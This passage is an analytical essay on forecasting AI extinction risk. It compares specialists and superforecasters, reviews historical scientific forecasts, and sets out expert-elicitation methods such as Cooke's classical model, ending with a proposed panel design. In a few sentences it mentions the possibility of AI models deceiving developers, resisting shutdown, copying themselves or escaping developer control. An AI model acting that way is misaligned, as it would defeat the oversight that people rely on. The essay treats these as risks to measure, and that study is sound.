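Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This is some evidence that AI specialists understand the early steps in the causal chain better, as one would expect. But specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove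 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who simply expect their own field to advance quickly would have had the same record.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

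To learn whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction, the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy. It found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of any long-term risk. Alvin Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track records is therefore little help here. Among the public, however, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates.

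One question that resolves in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about timing. Their answers suggest that this would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 to about 1%, or somewhat more if an earlier arrival gives AI more time to do harm. That would still be well below the 6% that AI specialists gave on the same assumption.

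## How well scientists have foreseen the dangers of their own inventions

Nobody will know for decades whether the tournament's forecasts for 2100 were accurate, but older warnings about new inventions can already be checked. Most of them had a technical part, about what the invention could do, and a social part, about who would use it, how soon, and how others would react. An estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction has both parts too. If scientists have usually been right about the technical part and wrong about the social part, that is a reason to trust a machine learning researcher more on what AI will be able to do than on what would follow.

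### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about turning one element into another by firing particles at its atoms. According to A. F.'s report in Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people hoping to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". In a milder version of the remark, he said only that nobody could do it with the means and knowledge of the time, which was true. In a stronger version, he said people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it profitable. Physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction nine years later.

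A. F. also recalls that in 1907 Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist of his day, had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still did not accept that atoms could change into one another. Rutherford, whose discovery Kelvin had dismissed, later dismissed the next step himself.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Berlin, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his later account, he was crossing a London street when he thought of an element whose atoms would split when hit by one neutron and release two. In a large enough lump, those neutrons would split two more atoms, then four, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ atoms would have split, nearly as many as in a kilogram of uranium and more than split in the Hiroshima bomb. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. He was right about the mechanism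 but suspected the wrong element, beryllium. Other physicists showed little interest until German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938.

Szilard was good at predicting politics too. When many people in Berlin assumed that civilised Germans would not tolerate anything rough, he kept two packed suitcases in his room. He took a nearly empty train to Vienna, and says the Nazis stopped the same train at the border the next day and interrogated everyone on it. He gave this account knowing how events had turned out, but he did leave Germany.

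The physicists who built the bomb at Los Alamos had to consider whether it might ignite the atmosphere. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against this in August 1946. The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than radiation cooled it. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, they found that radiation removed more energy than fusion added at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at a temperature that no planned bomb could reach. They wanted more work done because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. A 1979 calculation by other physicists ruled out the danger for both the air and the oceans.

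Physicists could make this extinction forecast almost entirely from physics. Other people could check the calculation, which is better evidence that the physicists were right than the Earth's survival, since nobody would have been left to record a mistake. Teller wrote to a colleague in 1945 that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour rather than nature.

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory tried to forecast how other countries would respond to the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) did not claim authority on policy, but they predicted that an arms race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb unless countries agreed on effective international control. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. No such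 agreement followed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

James Franck and his colleagues predicted well how soon the Soviets could build an atomic bomb because the answer depended on science as well as politics. They knew that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and they thought a country covering a fifth of the Earth's land was very likely to have uranium. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years. Franck and his colleagues did not allow for Soviet spies, who saved some time, but they understood much better than Groves how easily a good physicist could repeat the work.

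The Chicago scientists did worse at predicting the power of the bomb itself. They expected that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test, five weeks later, was at least that powerful, and by 1954 the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons. Secrecy may have kept the designers' latest figures from the Chicago scientists, but hardly anyone would have guessed that bombs would become so powerful by 1954.

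The Franck Report's other social forecasts were mixed. The scientists thought the arms race was likely to lead to war, and that dispersing cities and factories was the only effective protection without an agreement. There has been no nuclear war, cities were not dispersed, and both sides came to rely on weapons that could survive a first strike. The scientists also doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would support using it first. In a Gallup poll taken days after Hiroshima, 85% approved of its use.

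In a 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states could build nuclear bombs in about six years. This was an engineering judgment, and probably a fair one. He also predicted that unless governments restricted the weapons, starting with a test ban, China and several other states would have a stock of them within six years, and some of the bombs would go off within ten. China tested a bomb in 1964, but no other new country had done so by the end of 1966. Most of the states that could have built bombs decided not to, and no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since Snow spoke.

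Snow claimed "the certainty of statistical truth" for this forecast. He was right that even a small yearly risk adds up to near certainty if it goes on for long enough, but he had no data on how large the risk was. Assume for simplicity that it is the same every year. For an explosion within ten years to be 95% likely, the yearly chance would have to be about 26%. The chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without one would then be

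(1 − 0.26)⁶⁶,

or roughly one in 400 million. With a yearly chance of 1%, an explosion within ten years would have been less than 10% likely, and the world would have had a 52% chance of lasting 66 years without one.

### Genes, ozone and computers

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Leading researchers had already asked colleagues to pause some experiments because they feared, for example, that bacteria carrying tumour virus genes might escape and infect people. The meeting agreed to resume most work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The hazard turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. The US government relaxed its rules within a few years, and nobody has traced an epidemic to a spliced organism.

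The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The biologists worried too much about accidents in their own laboratories and did not discuss what a government might deliberately do with the technique.

Thomas Midgley, who led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, demonstrated their safety in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. He was right that they were not poisonous or flammable, but he did not know what they would do twenty kilometres up. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists who had not invented CFCs, worked out that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine,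 which would destroy ozone.

Molina and Rowland correctly identified how CFCs destroy ozone. Scientists' estimates of the eventual damage then rose and fell for a decade, and nobody predicted the hole in the ozone layer that British researchers reported over Antarctica in 1985. Reactions on icy polar clouds, which the models had left out, were destroying ozone much faster than expected.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), wrote in 1950 that automatic factories could be ten or twenty years away. He thought they would cause far worse unemployment than the Great Depression had. General Motors put an industrial robot to work in 1961, but factories without workers did not arrive. Annual unemployment in the United States stayed below 7% until 1975, compared with about 25% at the worst of the 1930s.

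In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs learned to match radiologists at spotting particular conditions on a scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, and demand for scans kept growing. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 50% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

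OpenAI made a more cautious forecast in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company was right that larger models would write more convincing text, and it has caught propagandists using its later, far better models.

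### Whether scientists do better on mechanisms

| Who and when | Forecast | Technical part | Social part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | No useful power from atoms | Wrong within nine years | None |
| Szilard, 1933–34 | A chain reaction could release the energy | Right, except for the element | None in the patent; right about the Nazis |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | An arms race, then probably war | Far too low on the power of bombs | Right about the race, wrong so far about war |
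| Los Alamos physicists, 1946 | A bomb would not ignite the air | Right | None |
| Wiener, 1950 | Automatic factories and mass unemployment | Partly right | Wrong |
| Snow, 1960 | Many nuclear states, and explosions within ten years | Probably right about who could build bombs | Right about China, otherwise wrong |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | CFCs would destroy ozone | Right, but missed the Antarctic hole | None |
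| Asilomar, 1975 | Spliced organisms might escape and cause disease | Hazard much smaller than feared | Left weapons out |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would replace radiologists | Right on some narrow tasks | Wrong |
| OpenAI, 2019 | People would misuse GPT-2 | Right that larger models write better | Several years early |

Five of these forecasts, by Franck's group, Snow, Wiener, Hinton and OpenAI, had both a technical and a social part that can be checked. The technical part was more accurate in four of them. If the two parts were equally hard to get right, there would still be about a 19% chance of the technical part being more accurate in at least four of the five, so this result would prove little even if the forecasts were a random sample.

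The sample is not random either, since Rutherford's remark is famous for being wrong and Szilard's idea for working. Szilard had read about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, in which they destroy the world's major cities in a war that starts in 1956. Wells foresaw the weapon better than Rutherford did, but there is no list of novelists whose imagined superweapons were never built to compare him against. The scores also depend on judgment. Someone who thought Wiener meant factories without any workers would mark his technical forecast wrong as well.

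The forecasts were all poorly timed, some too late and others too early. The pessimistic version of Rutherford's forecast was too slow, Franck's group allowed ten years for something that took five weeks, and Hinton and OpenAI gave dates that were too early. These errors give no reason to lengthen or shorten Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate, but they are a reason to distrust any precise date.

### Studies that count every forecast

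Researchers can avoid hand-picking by checking every forecast in a set of old forecasts. George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) did this for predictions Americans made in those years, and came closest to testing the hypothesis directly. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technology itself, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

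Wise's results suggest that everybody finds the social effects of technology harder to predict than technical change, not that scientists predict technical change well. This weakens the case for relying on machine learning researchers, and equally the case for replacing them with virologists. Forecasters may also have improved since 1940. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists beat superforecasters at predicting AI results, though not across all subjects.

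| Study | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Under half |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios for mental health care, 1981 for 2011 | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies forecast 11 or more years ahead | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 1990s for 2020 | 76% (average score) |

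In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge a 1967 list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half were correct in the other fields, which means Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

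Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar split. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), they took 81 forecasts from five sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior army scientists to score their accuracy from 0 to 1. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about technologies with physical effects averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, while those about weapons that fire at visible targets, such as lasers, scored only 0.50.

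If that pattern holds for AI, forecasts of what models can do on a computer should be more reliable than forecasts of robots, engineered pathogens or the molecular factories that Drexler's followers expected long ago. Albright explains the pattern by noting that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967. AI researchers also have trends to extend, but trends can end. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction in the 1900s and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

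The hit rates range from 14% to 76% largely because the researchers scored forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a technology forecast for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020 in any country, even if only as a fully tested prototype. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and scored the forecasts two years early. Under their rules, a forecaster who named things already in development would have scored well.

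Their 76% is even weaker evidence about danger, because they left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all discussion of strategy. They also did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, though they consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction. A similar study of forecasts from 1945 could have given Franck's group full marks for predicting the 20,000-ton bomb without mentioning the hydrogen bomb. People who worry about AI are often most afraid of something nobody has forecast.

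### Warnings that people act on

A warning that people act on can look false afterwards, because the disaster does not happen. Suppose a reader thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or groundless. If it is sound, the chance of disaster is 80% when people ignore it and 5% when they act on it. If it is groundless, the chance is 1% either way. When no disaster follows, the probability that the warning was sound falls to about 17% if people ignored it, but only to about 49% if they acted on it.

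| What people did | Chance that the warning was sound |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.99) = 17% |
| Acted on it | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) = 49% |

If people ignored a warning and the predicted disaster never happened, that is good evidence the warning was wrong. If they acted on it, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence either way, and the reader should still be close to 50% on whether the warning was right. Both those who gave the warning and those who mocked it can then claim to have been right.

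Snow's forecast falls somewhere between these cases. He had said disaster was certain if there was no agreement on nuclear tests and the arms race accelerated. Governments banned all but underground tests in 1963 and agreed a treaty in 1968 to stop the weapons spreading, so his defenders can say that politicians listened. Even so, the two superpowers went on building and testing bombs. The treaties may explain why so few other countries joined the arms race, but they don't justify his claim of certainty.

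Asilomar is easier to judge because regulators later removed many of the precautions. If the rules had been all that prevented epidemics, relaxing them should have led to some, and it didn't. A warning can be tested this way only when people can relax precautions gradually and survive being wrong. Testing a warning about extinction this way might leave no chance to correct a mistake.

The ozone warning is the best example of a heeded warning that can still be confirmed, because scientists could measure the mechanism while it was doing damage. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the Antarctic hole and found that ozone fell where a chlorine compound rose. Governments agreed that year to cut production of CFCs and later banned most of it. A simulation led by NASA's Paul Newman, published in 2009, suggested that without those controls about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been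 lost by 2065. Nobody can observe that outcome directly, but the chemistry behind the simulation has passed many real-world tests.

Tests of whether AI models deceive their developers or resist being switched off would help people judge a warning about loss of control, even if precautions prevented that loss. For the later steps to extinction, nobody has evidence comparable to the chemistry behind warnings about the ozone layer.

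Acting on a warning can also create the danger. Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had pushed for the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one first. By June 1945, the Germans had apparently not got nearly as far. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and were working on a weapon. But the fear was a social forecast as much as a technical one, and it started the project whose consequences Franck and colleagues were now trying to predict.

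## How a multidisciplinary estimate could be made

Nobody is an expert on every step from a training run to human extinction, so a better estimate would have to combine the judgments of people from several fields. Risk analysts do this with structured expert elicitation, which has set rules for collecting, testing and combining experts' probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in 1975, in its study of reactor safety, and found big differences between its experts. Volcanologists, engineers and health agencies have since used it to estimate quantities they cannot measure directly.

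### The steps

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, review how such studies work. The details vary, but most include these steps:

1. The organisers choose experts, usually from the research literature and colleagues' recommendations.
2. They define each quantity precisely enough for all the experts to understand it in the same way, and try out the questions beforehand.
3. They write test questions whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't.
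4. They train the experts in stating probabilities, and each expert answers privately.
5. In some versions, the experts discuss their reasons and revise their answers.
6. The organisers combine the answers and document how they did it.

Reputation is a poor guide to whose answers should count most. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance on test questions. The test questions have to come from the experts' own field. Experts do no better than anyone else on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their answers to those don't predict how well they judge matters in their field.

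### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known way of using test questions. In his classical model, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure for every quantity, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her low figures, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high figures.

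Her calibration score measures how far the results depart from that pattern. For *N* test questions, let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of true answers that fell in the four bands, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares. The analyst calculates

T = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)],

where an empty band counts as zero. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

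An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrow compared with the whole span of plausible values. Her weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score.

Analysts usually also set a cutoff for calibration, below which an expert's weight is zero.

The TU Delft course page *The calibration score of the DM (2)* has an invented example with three experts and five test questions.

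| Expert | True answers outside her 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0% |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 43% |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 57% |

For Expert B, two true answers fell between her low and middle figures, two between her middle and high figures, and one above her high figure. Her T is therefore 10 × [0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] = 1.83, which gives a score of 0.608. Expert A gave the narrowest ranges, but none contained the true answer, so she has almost no influence. Expert C missed more often than B but received more weight because her ranges were much narrower.

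Five questions are too few to separate B from C reliably. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe that even ten are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. This is a good reason not to rely on small differences in weight, but experts often differ greatly in calibration. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 test questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion, and two of them received all the weight.

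In the Delphi method, the main alternative, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds, ideally moving towards agreement. Usually nobody tests the experts. Delphi rounds are better for catching misunderstandings and for passing facts between fields, which matters when a virologist and an AI researcher are judging the same link. But if most of a panel is overconfident, discussion may not correct this, and without testing nobody would find out.

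### What decades of use show

The European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the classical model for nuclear safety in the 1990s. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it throughout a volcanic eruption that began in 1995. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports on 49 studies since 2006. Of the 516 experts, only 133 had a calibration score above 5%. If everyone had been well calibrated and the test questions independent, about 490 would have scored above 5%. These were established specialists answering questions about their own subjects, so a machine learning researcher's probabilities for AI could be badly calibrated too.

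To check whether the weights helped, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average in 42 of the 49 studies. It did better because its ranges were narrower, although its average calibration score was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). The researchers also shuffled answers at random between the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ by luck alone. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration was better than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, which would happen by luck in only two or three. This suggests that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

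All of this evidence comes from test questions. People use the method when they cannot observe the answer, so they rarely learn whether the final estimate was right. Researchers later observed the quantities of interest in only two of 45 studies up to 2006, and had observed them in none of the 33 later studies that Colson and Cooke analysed. Montserrat and the nuclear industry show that officials will use such estimates in serious decisions, but they are weaker evidence that the estimates were accurate.

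### What people have tried for AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

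| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the increased attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release as a reason, not anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock.

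The organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates most. For example, someone might put the risk at 25%, think a question has a 20% chance of being answered yes, and expect to move to 6.2% if it is and 29.7% if it isn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to 25%, but either answer would change her estimate. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 on average.

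Nearly all the participants expected AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable thinking to exist by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would be far beyond humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Machine learning researchers have evidence on the first two questions. The other two involve epidemics, remote communities and governments, and the institute had recruited people for their views on AI risk rather than their knowledge of those subjects. Eight more weeks with the same 22 people might have changed little, but a few epidemiologists and emergency planners could have brought evidence that neither side had.

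The Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a similar gap. Its 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. To take part, people needed two years in a relevant AI role or at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk. They decided for themselves which risks they knew enough to rate, so someone without any training in biology could have rated the category that includes biological weapons. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and nobody tested their calibration.

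The study's threshold for a catastrophe, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was also far below extinction, since a million people are about 0.01% of humanity. The organisers warn against combining the 18 figures, because they never asked how the risks overlap. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If a single disaster would count under most of the 18 risks, the chance could be much closer to the 21.5% that the experts gave to the worst outcomes from dangerous AI capabilities.

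The Forecasting Research Institute has made three other attempts that are more directly relevant to a multidisciplinary estimate. For its conditional trees project, published in 2024, it interviewed AI experts and superforecasters and arranged the events they thought most informative into a branching sequence, with each probability depending on the events before it. On average, the questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative about the risk of extinction as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But most of the interviews were with AI specialists, so they probably missed some events that a nuclear strategist would have chosen.

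Its 2025 study of AI and biological risk comes closest to the right division of labour. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Their judgment about epidemics may have been good, but their forecast about AI was wrong. Because the institute had asked the two questions separately, anyone could correct the AI forecast without discarding the epidemic estimates.

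The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for forecasts every month. Most questions are about AI's progress and effects over the next few years. After a few years, the institute will know which members forecast well and could give their forecasts more weight in later studies.

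### A design with a panel for each link

The organisers of a multidisciplinary estimate could first specify the event, the period and the conditions, because even careful people interpret "catastrophe" differently. One reader of the adversarial collaboration, who expects AI takeovers that leave many people alive, thought its definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he worried about. The organisers could define extinction using the 2022 tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors and estimate lasting loss of control separately.

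The organisers would then recruit a separate panel for each link and give every panel the same written account of what had already gone wrong. Each panel should include one or two people from the panels before and after it, so that the virologists could ask what the AI in the scenario can do. Members would answer test questions and estimate privately, discuss their reasons over one or two Delphi rounds, and give final answers, again privately. The organisers would weight those answers by the test scores.

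The test questions would differ by field. AI researchers could predict the results of safety tests that a laboratory has finished but not published. Virologists could do the same for unpublished experiments on how long a virus survives in air. Emergency planners could estimate how many days particular governments took to act in past emergencies that few people remember. Geographers could estimate how many weeks of food particular islands had stored.

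Cooke's test scores estimates of quantities, not of the chance of a single event, so the organisers should ask for quantities where they can. An epidemiologist could give a range for how many days a disease would take to reach an isolated valley, and an emergency planner could give a range for how many days the valley would take to close its road. The organisers could then use the two ranges to calculate the chance that the disease arrives before the road closes.

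Panels should also give answers for more than one scenario, because the links depend on one another. The following table uses invented figures and assumes that a superintelligence already exists. Each question assumes that the answers to those above it were yes.

| Question | Panel | If AI abilities rose suddenly | If they rose gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its developers lose control of it? | Machine learning, computer security | 40% | 10% |
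| Does it get a weapon that could kill worldwide? | Virology, nuclear security, engineering | 50% | 10% |
| Do governments fail to stop it? | Emergency management, political science | 80% | 30% |
| Do fewer than 5,000 people survive? | Epidemiology, geography, agriculture | 20% | 10% |
| All four | | 3.2% | 0.03% |

If the machine learning panel gives a sudden rise a 30% chance, the total is

0.3 × 3.2% + 0.7 × 0.03% = 0.98%.

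If every panel had instead averaged over the two futures before answering, the four figures would have been 19%, 22%, 45% and 13%, and their product only 0.24%. Nearly all the risk in the table comes from the sudden case, so evidence on how abruptly AI improves would change the total more than a better estimate of any later step in the gradual case. Other routes, such as a war that people start because of AI, would need separate tables.

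### What would still defeat it

Two futures would not capture every way the links depend on each other. If secrecy slowed both governments and epidemiologists, for example, the product would be too low even within one column. Nuclear safety researchers have faced the same problem, and in *Building on Foundations* Cooke credits their work in the 1990s with developing ways to ask experts how one uncertain quantity depends on another. An analyst can ask an engineer how likely one valve is to fail early given that a similar valve already has. It is much harder to find anyone who can say how a failure of AI testing in California would change the chance of a border closing in Indonesia. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that it doesn't know how strongly its cruxes are correlated.

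Test questions can be correlated too. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the usual score treats every question as separate evidence, so it underrates well-calibrated experts when one surprise affects many answers. In his simulations, it rejected up to 68% of these experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He proposes a correction to the score, but correlated questions still provide less information. In his model, if every pair of questions had a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them would provide more information than about 15 independent ones. This matters most for the machine learning panel, because faster progress would affect almost every question about AI at once.

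Cooke's method assumes that performance on the test questions is representative of performance on the questions of interest, according to TU Delft's *Introduction to expert judgment*. No test question can be about a superintelligence, and a researcher who predicts the behaviour of present models well may have no special insight into one that is far better than she is at everything. Colson and Cooke say expert judgment suits a question such as how toxic a new substance is to humans, where people could in theory take the measurement and have made related ones. They say it does not suit fields without relevant expertise and related measurements, and give "the behavior of a god" as an example. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour, which applies to both the governments in the table and a superintelligence.

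Even good answers from the panels could mislead if the members were unrepresentative of their fields. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried experts were referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, while the sceptics were chosen for their scepticism. Some of the experts in the Delphi study had nominated themselves. A study of this design would take weeks of each person's time, and a virologist who considers the subject absurd is unlikely to volunteer. To reduce this bias, the study's organisers could draw names at random from the membership lists of scientific societies, pay people properly, and publish how many refused. Even then, if nine in ten virologists refused, the virology panel would consist of people who already thought the question worth several weeks of their time.
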